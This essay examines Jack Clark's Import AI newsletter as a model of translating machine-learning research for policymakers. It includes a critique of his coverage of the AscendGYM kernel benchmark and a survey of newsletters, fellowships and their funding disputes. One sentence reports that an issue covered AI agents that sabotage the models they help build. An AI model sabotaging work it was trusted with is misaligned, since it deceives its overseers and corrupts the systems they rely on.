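# Making machine-learning research legible to policymakers: Jack Clark's Import AI and the work of the technical translator

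## What Import AI is and what a technical translator does

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence that Jack Clark, a former technology reporter and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written since August 2016. In each issue, Clark summarises recent machine-learning papers and explains why they matter. The newsletter is one response to a common problem in AI policy. Most people who make decisions about AI cannot read these papers, and the researchers who write them seldom know how governments reach decisions or what officials need from researchers.

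In mid-2018, Clark covered two papers in *Import AI* #97 and #98 that show both sides of the problem. In one, American and European researchers described software that lets one person control the head, face and eyes of another person in existing video. They demonstrated it by transferring Barack Obama's expressions onto Vladimir Putin. Their discussion of possible uses included things like dubbing but left out politics, which Clark found astonishing. The other paper described a drone surveillance system that picks out people punching, stabbing or shooting others in a crowd, with accuracy above 90 percent. A legislator's aide who saw only that figure might think the drone was ready for the police to buy. Clark looked at the data, about 2,000 images the researchers had staged with people overacting the violence, and doubted that the score meant much for a real crowd.

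A technical translator is someone who understands AI research well enough to explain it accurately to policymakers, meaning legislators, officials, regulators and the staff who advise them. The translator often works from a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly, frequently on the site arXiv, before any journal or conference has reviewed it. Many claims in preprints are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The translator therefore often has to judge a result before any reviewer has, and has to know what a benchmark does not measure.

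A translator explains the facts and the options, while an advocate presses for a particular policy. In practice the same person may do both within a few lines. Clark (2018), in *Import AI #83*, described a 101-page report on malicious uses of AI that he had helped to write. In the same item he argued that regulation to stop bad people misusing AI was mostly a non-starter, and that the field should look to community norms and new kinds of governance. That argument was advocacy, and a reader in a hurry could easily mistake it for part of his translation of the report.

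Two more terms are useful for judging this work as a career. Work is high-leverage when each hour has a large effect on outcomes, and neglected when so few people do it, relative to its value, that one more would make a real difference. In *Whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, a podcast episode from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Clark described how AI had become political, with employees at Google, Amazon and Microsoft pushing back against its use in drones and facial recognition, and politicians realising that it was important.

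### How the newsletter took shape

The early issues of Import AI do not read as if Clark built it for people in government, though he went on to lead policy at two AI companies. His first *Import AI* (2016), dated 1 August, is a short list of links with a few lines of comment on each. It opens with generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which two neural networks train against each other, one producing fake images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. The next item is a paper on the sexist associations that language software picks up from biased data. A later item covers layer normalisation, a technique that shortens the training of recurrent networks, which process data in sequence. Clark linked to code for it and told readers to try it themselves. A government official would have had little use for that link, and Clark named no policy audience in the issue.

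Three weeks later, on 22 August, Clark announced in *Import AI* 4 that he was joining OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, as Strategy and Communications Director. The job was "explaining AI to the world", and he listed journalists, researchers and regulators among the people he would explain it to. The newsletter therefore mentioned regulators in its first month, but as an audience for Clark's new job. He would continue the newsletter in his spare time.

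Clark wrote about regulation only occasionally in the first few months of *Import AI*. In issue 3 he passed on a lawyer's argument that the legal profession might want to regulate the companies that build its AI tools, and in issue 6 he relayed a Stanford study panel's advice that governments employ more AI experts. He gave far more space to programming frameworks, datasets and chips. He wrote for readers who could build things, and in issue 5 he asked whether someone could make a small application that estimates how much training data a task needs. When he dismissed a paper on inferring criminality from photographs of faces as modern phrenology, a few readers replied that the experiment might be worth running, and he reported the exchange in the next issue.

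Clark also wrote about social consequences from the newsletter's first month, when he warned that new tools for manipulating video would lead to new forms of propaganda. In *Import AI* 15, in November 2016, he covered LipNet, lip-reading software from Oxford and the AI lab DeepMind that was around 93 percent accurate, better than human experts. He added that the system had learned from simple sentences with a tiny vocabulary, such as "place blue in m 1 soon", so it did not yet work on real speech. He set out what researchers would have to collect and build before it could, and guessed that people with secrets might one day wear masks to hide their lips from cameras. The item already contained most of what Clark later sorted under fixed headings.

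Oddly, fiction was the first of the fixed headings to arrive. *Import Ai* 17 (Clark, 2016), dated 21 November 2016, ended with a short story, after readers had voted for Clark to include something "crazy&weird". It is set in 2025 in an unlit Chinese factory, where robots invent new versions of the products they make, try them on a focus group and shift production towards whatever sells. Two issues later the story came from a reader. By early 2017, in *Import AI* 29, Clark was running the stories under the heading "Tech tales".

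The regular paragraph on why a result matters took much longer to appear. In autumn 2017, an item in *Import AI* 61 or 62 typically closed with a link to the source, and any comment on its importance had no set place in the text. That December, Clark asked "Why does that matter?" once in *Import AI* 72, in an item about Google's new AI chips. In issue 83, on 26 February 2018, two items had a paragraph headed "Why it matters" and two had one headed "What it means", so he had evidently not settled on a form. On 14 May, Clark (2018) used "Why it matters" in four of the five main items in *Import AI* 94. The habit therefore dates from the spring of 2018, more than a year and a half after the launch. Around the end of 2019, Clark was using the wording "Why this matters".

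A section on policy came last. Clark (2018) introduced it in *Import AI #98* on 11 June 2018. Matthew van der Merwe, a reader who had offered to contribute, wrote it, and Clark lightly edited it. The first instalment covered India's national AI strategy. It listed the five sectors where the Indian government saw a case for public support, including healthcare and agriculture, and barriers such as a lack of research expertise. The next issue had no policy section, and Clark mixed policy news, including the European Commission's choice of 52 AI advisers, with his own research items.

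These changes came while Clark was spending a lot of time with governments. In the spring of 2018 he testified to a House subcommittee on behalf of OpenAI and the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI. The biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published that April also mentions work with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and a new place on a think-tank task force on AI and national security. Contact with officials may have taught Clark to spell out the significance of each paper, but he did not give that reason in the issues where the label appeared, and the paragraph is as useful to an engineer skimming papers as it is to a congressional aide.

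### What is supposed to follow from legibility

In 2016 Clark introduced Import AI as "a newsletter about artificial intelligence". He now describes it as his attempt to help with what he considers the greatest challenge of the century, making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. Clark uses "legible" to describe technical work presented so that people outside the field can understand it and act on it.

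The theory behind this borrows the term "information asymmetry" from economics, where it describes a deal in which one party knows much more than the other, as the seller of a used car knows more than the buyer. AI developers know what their systems can do and roughly how fast they are improving, while legislators and the public find out late and in fragments. Explanation is meant to close these gaps by giving people outside the field a more accurate picture of the technology. Clark believes that once the gaps close, "we will naturally build the infrastructures necessary to maintain stability" in a period of great change.

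The first step is plausible, but Clark supports the second with little more than the word "naturally". He does not say who will build these infrastructures, or why people who understand a problem would agree on what to do about it. Legislators who understand a technology can still disagree about it because they want different things or answer to different voters. Clark also does not define the infrastructures, though the remedies he listed in issue 83, which included information-sharing standards, norms and governance, give some idea of what he may have in mind. His statement of purpose also refers to "a large number of people", which makes policymakers one audience among several.

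The AI Index shows how far the mechanism can get in a favourable case. Its founders set out to collect figures on AI that nobody had gathered in one place, from course enrolments and funding to technical performance. Soon after the first report came out in late 2017, Clark and a colleague presented it in Beijing to Chinese academics and government officials. By June 2018, Jason Furman, who had chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Robert Seamans were using its figures in a report on AI and the economy. These figures covered the fall in error rates on an image-recognition benchmark and a ninefold rise in AI papers since 1996. Information had moved from the field to people whom governments listen to, as Clark's first step requires, but these examples don't show whether any government then built something with it.

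The newsletter now gives paying subscribers early access to special essays and analysis, which is slightly at odds with the aim of closing gaps. Clark calls this an experiment and says some of the material will become public later.

### Clark's roles and the newsletter's readers

Before joining OpenAI, Clark covered distributed systems (software that runs across many computers) for the technology site The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg. He rose to policy director at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic. He describes himself as Anthropic's Head of Policy, but *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists him as Head of Public Benefit. He has worked for AI developers for nearly the whole life of the newsletter, so he has a stake in the policies it may inform.

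Alongside these jobs, Clark has held several advisory posts. He was a founding member of the AI Index, where he served from 2017 to 2024, and he sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, from 2021 to 2024. According to the OECD's *Jack Clark*, a biography from 2022, he also co-chaired an OECD working group on how to classify and define AI systems. This work is also a form of translation, because a government that wants to write rules for AI systems has to settle what counts as one, and the people drafting the definition need to know which distinctions an engineer would recognise.

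The readership has grown about tenfold since Clark's first years at OpenAI. His House biography of April 2018 gave a figure of more than ten thousand, and his OECD biography in 2022 gave more than 25,000. The biography on his own site gives 70,000 a week, and his ITU profile more than 100,000. People usually supply their own biographies, so these numbers are probably Clark's own, and it is unclear whether they count subscribers or people who open the email. The biographies' description of the newsletter also changed, from "cutting-edge AI research and applications" in 2018 to "AI and AI policy" by 2022, which matches the shift in the issues themselves.

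No available figure shows how many of these readers are policymakers. The closest description of them is the word "experts" in the 2018 biography, and that word fits machine-learning engineers at least as well as Senate aides.

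## Turning a paper into something a policymaker can use

### Finding and choosing papers

Clark read AI papers in bulk before he started his newsletter. In June 2026 he told the hosts of Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that, as a Bloomberg reporter, he had printed out research papers and drawn graphs of the field's progress for about two years. According to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, an edited transcript, he tracked computer vision and the skill of AI agents at Atari games. Because he read so many papers, he could see the start of the same exponential curve in vision, sound, video and gameplay, and he concluded that AI was a general-purpose technology. He also noticed across the papers that researchers were all using Nvidia's chips, and pitched a story about it that never ran.

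Recollections from ten years later usually make the work sound tidier than it was, but this one has some support. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has recalled that as a doctoral student he kept answering only one technology reporter, Clark, because Clark read the papers and asked informed questions. The anecdote appears in 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of Clark.

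A translator can start from the papers, as Clark does, or from a decision that a policymaker has to make. Someone who starts from the papers may catch a development that nobody in government has asked about yet, but will read a lot that is no use to any particular office. Someone who starts from a decision, such as whether to tighten a rule on chip exports, has less to read and is writing for a policymaker who already wants the answer, but misses unexpected developments.

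Clark heavily favoured benchmarks in autumn 2026, covering at least nine in issues 476, 478, 481, 482 and 483, published between 12 October and 30 November. Benchmarks suit a weekly writer because they produce a number and researchers can run them again on newer models. Clark (2026) continued the habit behind his Bloomberg graphs when he returned, in *Import AI 478*, to ProgramBench, a test in which AI systems rebuild existing software from scratch. Every model had scored zero in May, and by October the best one fully rebuilt 18.5 percent of the programs.

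Clark follows a few themes from week to week. One is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Import AI 481* (2026) he covered agents that spend money to train models, and agents that sabotage the models they are helping to build. In *Import AI 477* (2026) he called another theme, AI in science, a "megatrend" of the year's coverage. He also covers subjects such as robotics, the space industry and, in *Import AI 471* (2026), a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents.

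Themes help readers, since each paper adds to something they already know. They also make it easy for a writer to pick only the papers that fit. Some results that cut against the theme still get in, which is a good sign. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 483*, gave a long item to a Chinese materials science benchmark on which no model got more than 19 percent of the basic tasks right, and reported that AI systems still struggle to carry out experiments on their own.

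### A worked example: software for Huawei's chips

Most research items in Import AI have the same parts. A bold headline gives the news, and a line in italics underneath gives Clark's angle on it. The opening paragraph names the people who did the work and describes what they made, so readers who stop there still know both. Short paragraphs with bold labels then explain the method and the results, a "Why this matters" section explains the significance, and links lead to the paper and any code.

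Clark (2026) used this form in *Import AI 482* on 23 November for AscendGYM, a benchmark that measures how well AI can speed up kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. A kernel is a small program that tells a chip how to carry out one kind of calculation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. An AI model runs its kernels over and over, so faster kernels let the same chip do more work. Writing them is specialist work. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CANN Bench* that engineers working on Ascend chips have to control how data moves through the chip's memory, and decide how to cut it into blocks and schedule the chip's processing units. Nvidia's chips require similar work, and much of it has to be redone for new kinds of AI model.

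Clark's item is based on *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research organisation. The researchers collected 48 working kernels from real AI workloads and reported results for the 17 in the easiest group. They paired AI models with coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and gave each pairing up to 80 attempts to make a kernel faster. After each attempt, their software compiled the new kernel, checked that its output was still correct and timed it on a Huawei chip.

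Most of the gains were small, with about 70 percent of the pairings achieving an average speed-up below 1.2 times. The strongest pairing, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, more than doubled the speed of seven of the 17 kernels.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Clark's item |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Make a working kernel faster without breaking it | The same, in a direct quotation |
| Size of the test | 48 kernels, with results for 17 | Left out |
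| Speed gains | Mostly below 1.2 times | A ranking of models, with no figures |
| Tokens (chunks of text) per task | 140.4 million for GPT-5.6 in Codex, 81.75 million for Opus 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 is the "more token efficient" |
| Export controls and RSI | Not discussed | In the opening and under "Why this matters" |

Some of the details Clark left out, such as the formula that combines speed and cost into one score, would only have slowed his readers down. Leaving out the speed gains is harder to defend, because his argument about export controls depends on how large they are. Yet he included a sentence on the benchmark's testing software, which a policymaker could do without.

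Clark's line on tokens reverses what the paper reports for each model's best pairing. He may have been thinking of the number of exchanges with the model, which was higher for Opus 5. The mistake makes his own employer's model look worse, so favouritism does not explain it. Such mistakes are easy to make in a weekly newsletter, but checking each sentence against the results section before publishing would have caught this one.

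Zhang and colleagues do not mention export controls. Clark makes that link himself. He reasons that the controls keep Chinese organisations from getting the best Western chips and push them to use Huawei's instead. AI agents can help write kernels that get more work out of Huawei's chips, so they could help narrow the gap that the controls are meant to maintain.

Each step is plausible, but the paper supports only some of them. One kernel in the test took up 8.77 percent of a small language model's computing time. Doubling that kernel's speed would cut the model's total time by about 4.4 percent, and making it 1.2 times as fast would cut the total by about 1.5 percent. Gains on many kernels add up, but even making every kernel 1.2 times as fast would cut the total time by only a sixth.

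Zhang and colleagues measured each new kernel against the old one on the same Huawei chip, so their results don't show whether the gap with Western chips is narrowing. Engineers also use AI agents to tune kernels for Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so both sides may speed up together. The two best models in the test were also American, which complicates the claim that China is improving its AI by itself. Clark has good grounds for telling people to watch this kind of work, but much weaker grounds for calling it "an essential ingredient" of rapid Chinese progress.

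### A version for a legislator's aide

An aide has less time than a newsletter reader and probably will not open the paper. A version of about 120 words could read:

> Researchers at a Shenzhen institute have built a test of how well AI agents can speed up software for Huawei's AI chips. Export controls keep the best Western chips from Chinese developers, which pushes them towards Huawei's. The agents rewrote kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations. On the 17 kernels tested so far, most pairings of an AI model with a coding tool made the software less than 20 percent faster on average. An American model, Claude Opus 5, produced the best results. The paper is a preprint and does not compare Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. In our assessment, not the authors', better software could weaken chip controls over time, but this test does not show how much.

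The opening sentence says who did what, in words the aide could repeat to the legislator. The sentence on export controls explains why this aide is receiving the item, and it comes early because the aide will decide there whether to keep reading. The item defines "kernels" because the word will come up again in any conversation with an engineer. The sentence with the figures gives the size of the effect and the size of the test together, which makes it harder to quote one without the other.

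Naming the best model gives the aide a fact relevant to a different policy question, who can use American models. The sentence about the preprint prevents the two most likely misreadings, that the result is settled and that Huawei has caught up. The assessment comes last and is labeled, so an aide who disagrees can delete it and still have an accurate summary.

### What a number needs around it

Clark (2026) gave the numbers more context in another item, from *Import AI 476*. It covered Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of 522 questions about things that a picture or video implies without showing. One question asks whether more books would fit on a shelf, and another whether a plough's chains are bearing its weight. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 percent. Clark also gave the human score of 93.1 percent, which shows that the model was failing questions most people find easy. Without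 that comparison, a reader could take 53.6 percent for a respectable result on a very hard exam.

A human baseline needs checking too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) took its baseline from 20 annotators. The researchers had discarded every question on which their reviewers disagreed, keeping 522 out of 3,466. This makes the answers more trustworthy but favours questions people find easy, so the human score was likely to be high. They also tested GPT-6 Astra without the pictures, and it scored 6.6 percent. Clark did not report that figure, but it is useful because it shows how little the model could get by guessing.

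He also listed the results for images, video, time and space as if they were four categories of question, but images and video are types of media, and he left out the categories of social understanding and abstract inference. GPT-6 Astra did worst on social understanding, scoring 46.1 percent against 89.1 for people. An official considering AI in care homes or schools would probably want that number most.

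Even with a good baseline, someone has to decide what the gap means. Guo and colleagues present it as a failing that current methods have done little to fix. Clark thought it more interesting that language models do so well on tasks that many people expected to require a different kind of system, one with an internal model of physical space.

The paper contains evidence for both readings. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 30 percent, so progress has been quick. But when the researchers gave models tools such as zooming and cropping, most kinds of error became rarer, while mistakes about depth hardly changed. People who think AI needs a model of space would cite that result. A policymaker who read only Clark's paragraph would get a defensible view, but would not know that the paper also contains evidence for another.

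Sometimes a translator can leave out the technical core entirely. In issue 478, Clark described how Resolution, an AI safety organisation, had used agents to formalise a famous theorem in geometry, which means rewriting its proof so that a computer can check every step. He told readers "I'll skip over the math" and described the method instead. A researcher worked with agents on a readable plan and a detailed one of 112 pages. Another agent then ran the project, assigning the mathematics, coding and checking. The project took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in AI usage, and produced about 600,000 lines of code.

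This works because a reader can understand Clark's point, that AI has made a very expensive kind of mathematics affordable, without knowing any geometry. The cost still needs context, just as the test score did. It covers AI usage but not the researcher's time or the earlier projects that produced the agents' skills, and Clark didn't estimate what the job would have cost before. A policymaker also needs to know that mathematicians had already proved the theorem. Clark mentioned that the plan followed existing literature, but a reader new to the subject could easily think the agents had discovered something.

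### Checks before publishing

A paper's status is the quickest thing to check. Clark labels many of his links "arXiv", which is enough for an engineer, but an aide may need the word "preprint" and a definition. The date also matters because authors revise preprints. For example, Zhang and colleagues plan to add results for the other 31 kernels, which are harder, and the average gain could change.

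Next, the translator should explain who made the benchmark and what they sell. Elorian, which built Humanity's Sixth Sense with the data company Scale AI, is developing its own visual AI. One of its founders believes the big labs' models have the visual intelligence of a three-year-old, according to Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026). Low scores for those models are good for Elorian's business. That does not make the scores wrong. Guo and colleagues had AI models from three companies grade a sample of the answers, with over 95 percent agreement. But Clark called Elorian only an "AI startup", and a few more words would have let readers judge for themselves. He also called Resolution a startup, although it describes itself as a nonprofit.

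Rankings based on small samples are less firm than they look. In issue 483, Clark reported a robotics test of 60 tasks on which the top three models scored 21.67, 15 and 13.33 percent. Those percentages equal 13, 9 and 8 tasks, so only one task separates second from third. Converting percentages back into counts takes a minute and often changes how a result should be worded.

The check should cover the exact model, its settings and the tool around it. The "GPT-5.6" in Clark's kernel item was a version called Terra, and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were already available when he wrote. Terra made kernels 1.69 times as fast on average in Codex but only 1.05 times in Claude Code. A sentence about what "AI" can or cannot do with Huawei's chips would leave out these details, and a legislator might still be quoting it a year later.

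Last, readers should be able to see where the findings stop and the writer's opinion starts. The "Why this matters" label largely makes this clear, and Clark often adds a signal of his own, such as "Personally, I find this reassuring" about the weak results in materials science. He is least careful in the italic line under the headline. The one for AscendGYM, "AscendGYM will help China do its own form of RSI", is a forecast that readers reach before they have seen any results. He could have marked it as a forecast by changing "will" to "could".

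## Choosing this work as a career: Clark's argument and the forms the job takes

### Clark's argument in 2019

Clark argued for technical translation as a career on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He recorded the episode in February 2019, on the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, and it came out in March. He was then OpenAI's policy director and spent about half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. He said there was "huge room for translators" and counted himself as one.

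Clark's argument starts with how technology companies usually deal with governments. They send someone who knows policy, often a lobbyist or a former politician, who relies on an engineer back at head office. The engineer has little idea how rules are made in Washington or Brussels, and the representative doesn't know the technology well enough to say where it is heading. Clark based this on what he had seen in the job, not on a survey. But Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI for four months in 2025, had a similar impression. In *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he told the host that he didn't know "tremendously more" than the host did about what goes on inside the leading labs.

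Clark also said that policy people think four to five years ahead but rarely hear a coherent technical account of that period, and that he had found it helpful to give them one. This claim about time horizons is the weakest part of his argument. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said that the White House chief of staff plans about ten days ahead and that people at that level want advice immediately. An agency official drafting a technical standard may well look years ahead, as Clark assumed, but a translator who wants to reach political staff needs to have the answer ready before anyone asks.

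Four or five years is also a long time in AI. Five years after the interview, in early 2024, ChatGPT had been out for more than a year. In the same conversation, Miles Brundage, Clark's colleague at OpenAI, suggested focusing on features of AI that are fairly safe to rely on, such as how easily a developer can copy a trained system and how much faster than people it can work. A translator can describe these to a policymaker with more confidence than they can predict the date of any particular advance.

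Clark's last premise was that there was demand for writing about AI, since staff working for politicians in every country he had visited had mentioned needing more to read about it. He therefore advised people to write a newsletter on a narrow topic within AI and policy, which would sharpen their thinking and let them befriend people they might later want to work with. He called this "unbelievably useful and high leverage", after warning listeners that he was "incredibly biased" because he wrote a newsletter himself.

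The bias matters less than the kind of evidence he had. Staff who agree to meet an AI lab's policy director are probably more interested in AI than most, and asking a visitor for reading material is easy and polite. Clark didn't say how many of them read what they got. His claim about the benefit to the writer is stronger, because it could be true even if hardly any policymakers subscribed.

### Where other advice differs

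Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a broader case in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that May. He said surveys of organisations working on AI risk had found shortages in communications and operations, and a continuing need for people in policy and government. While Clark wanted translators who could give a technical account of the future, Todd thinks people with no AI background can move into communications or policy within a couple of months by taking a short course, talking to people at the organisations they want to join, and producing a piece of work to show employers. He was promoting a careers book at the time, so he had reasons to be encouraging.

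Todd's case depends much more on urgency. He cited Clark's estimate of a 60 percent chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. If that is right, a translator who spends five years preparing could arrive after the main decisions have been made. The journalist Ezra Klein gave nearly the opposite advice in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought AI experts should move to Washington and spend years building relationships with people in government, instead of clustering in universities and labs.

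These views can be reconciled, since a newcomer might find a junior job in months and still need years to become the person a senator's office calls. Clark's own route fits neither view well. He has a humanities background, as Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* notes, and learned the field by reading papers as a reporter. Other people who recruit for AI policy address engineers. They argue that many engineers rule themselves out because they don't see themselves as political, even though think tanks struggle to hire people with technical backgrounds.

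### Four forms of the job

| Form | Audience | Independence | Pay | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Anyone who subscribes | High, unless the writer's employer has a stake | Often nothing at first | Start publishing |
| Reference report | Officials, advisers and other translators | Depends on the host and the reviewers | Usually a salary or an existing academic post | A research record or a staff job |
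| Fellowship in government | One office or committee | Low, since fellows work for their hosts | About $75,000 to $113,000 a year | Competitive application |
| Direct briefing | One lawmaker or official at a time | Depends on the employer | A salary | A job with a group that gives briefings |

Anyone can start a newsletter without permission, so the form suits people who are still testing whether they like the work. In 2019 Clark pointed to Charlotte Stix's newsletter on AI in Europe and a new one on India. Jeffrey Ding's *ChinAI* has a similarly narrow scope. Ding translates Chinese writing about AI into English for readers, most of whom could not read it otherwise. *Transformer* covers AI policy and politics as news.

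Zvi Mowshowitz ignores the advice about scope and writes very long roundups of nearly everything that happens in AI. This suits readers who want one source for everything, but a beginner would find it hard to copy. Someone who covers a single regulator or country can become the best source on it much sooner. Mowshowitz also disagrees with the usual advice on career capital (the skills, credentials and contacts people build up for later use), as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*.

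Reference reports trade speed for authority. The AI Index comes out only once a year, but an official can cite it without defending a newsletter writer's judgement. For the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, about 100 experts review the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it poses. The report contains no policy recommendations, so it is closer to pure translation than most of this work. Working on it suits established researchers better than newcomers.

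Fellowships place translators in the offices that make decisions. TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, including 15 in January 2026 (Khan, 2026, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*). Fellows research issues, brief members, prepare hearings and help write bills. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* offers early-career fellows $6,500 a month from January to October 2027, or $65,000 in total. Applicants need two to six years of experience, but government experience isn't required. In the 2026 round, TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* listed $96,720 a year for mid-career fellows.

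The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar programme that also covers federal agencies and think tanks, with placements of up to two years. It had more than 100 fellows and alumni by July 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon doesn't require policy experience either, and *2026 Horizon Fellowship* mentions historians, lawyers and doctors among the people Horizon has helped into public service. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists pay of $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows.

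Georgetown University's programme, described in *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*, is instead for staff who already work in Congress. They know how a bill moves and which members will object to it, so they only have to learn the technology.

### Who pays the fellows

Under a 1970 law, nonprofits can pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Congressional offices get expertise they could not otherwise afford, but someone outside the government chooses what kind of expertise to pay for.

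In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* started a long argument about this. It reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. The article warned that the network might crowd out other concerns about AI and benefit the leading companies. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article for Fortune, named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies with ties to Open Philanthropy and called Open Philanthropy's influence covert.

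The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start, and that Good Ventures, another Moskovitz organisation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. It also reported that Horizon's leaders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement fear an AI catastrophe, and many support controls on chip exports to China. Two Horizon fellows worked on those controls during their placements. Senator Jim Banks introduced a chip export bill after hosting a fellow, though his office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it.

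Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves decisions about the fellows' work to their hosts. It had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

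None of this evidence shows a funder telling a fellow what to do. National security hawks also support export controls, so a fellow who worked on them may have been doing what the office wanted. The better criticism is that a funder can influence policy offices without giving instructions. If it pays for many fellows who already take one kind of risk seriously, that risk will probably get more attention in the offices where they work.

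TechCongress has tried to avoid the problem by limiting its dependence on any one donor. It says no funder provides more than 20 percent of its budget or influences its choice of fellows, and that it serves both parties equally. Anyone considering a fellowship can ask the program for the same information before applying.

The dispute has since spread beyond fellowships. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's harms. Translators who take money from people close to the company can expect questions about it, even if their work is accurate.

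### When a briefing ends with a request

In direct briefings, the translator can hear questions and correct misunderstandings on the spot, but can also easily start persuading instead of explaining. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, reported in May 2025 that its staff had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers since late 2024. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

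ControlAI's staff explained how AI works and why experts worry about it, then asked lawmakers to support a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had done so. ControlAI was open about what it wanted, so lawmakers could take that into account when judging the briefing. But a briefing that leads up to a request may leave out facts that don't support the request. The number of supporters is also weak evidence of how well they understood the technology. A translator could give much the same briefing but, instead of making a request, describe two or three policies and the main objection to each.

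### Dean Ball's path

Ball is the best-known recent example of someone whose newsletter led to a government job. He started *Hyperdimensional* in January 2024 and became known for criticising SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. After the election that November, he published a list of what he thought the new administration should do. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people joining the administration got in touch. He came into contact with Michael Kratsios, the incoming director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who asked if he would like to work in government. The office's budget was so small that it took months to work out how to employ him.

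He became the main drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. His office controlled no money, so he depended on people wanting him in meetings. He told Statecraft that they did if they thought he would say something helpful. This was especially true of AI, which many officials had no settled way of thinking about.

Ball's case supports Clark's point about contacts less strongly than it appears to, because he had other advantages. He had spent ten years at think tanks before starting the newsletter. ExecutiveGov's *Dean Ball Named Senior Policy Adviser at White House S&T Office* lists more than six years at the Manhattan Institute, and FedScoop reported that he joined the White House from the Mercatus Center, where he had been a research fellow for a year. He had also been a conservative since he was 18, which must have helped with a Republican administration. The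 post that brought the calls was a list of recommendations, so it was advocacy more than translation. Successes like his are also easier to find, because people whose good newsletters led to nothing don't get interviewed about them.

Ball's experience is a better fit for Clark's other claim, that writing sharpens the writer's thinking. He said in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) that officials sometimes have 20 minutes or an hour to decide a complicated question, so they need well-developed ideas before they arrive. A year of weekly writing is a good way to develop them. He left that August partly because a White House adviser can't try out ideas in public, as a newsletter writer does.

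In June 2026, Dean Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). The team is separate from the company's lobbyists. Ball explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that it will work closely with technical staff and look six to twelve months ahead. OpenAI is therefore building something close to the role Clark described in 2019, though with a much shorter time horizon. Ball said he needed to be inside a lab to think clearly about what labs were becoming, and that he would keep writing independently.

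Despite these contacts, a senior Pentagon official was publicly attacking Dean Ball's views on regulation within weeks. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) said the attacks could complicate OpenAI's relations with the administration.

### Is the work still neglected?

Far more people do this work in Washington now than when Clark spoke. Besides TechCongress, Horizon and Georgetown, the research organisation GovAI ran a fellowship there from June to August (*DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced a group working on subjects such as how to evaluate advanced models for government use. A newcomer planning a general AI newsletter for congressional staff can no longer assume that nobody else is writing one.

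However, the totals make the field look more crowded than it is, because they add up people from many years and include specialists in biotechnology, climate and public health. TechCongress placed 15 technologists in January 2026. Even if each had gone to a different member of Congress, fewer than 3 percent of the 535 voting members would have had one.

Policymakers, at least senior ones, now have more to read than they have time for. While Ball was at the White House, he usually had 30 to 40 unread messages, many of them asking him to read something. Another general summary would have added to that backlog, but a clear answer to a question he was already facing might have saved him an hour.

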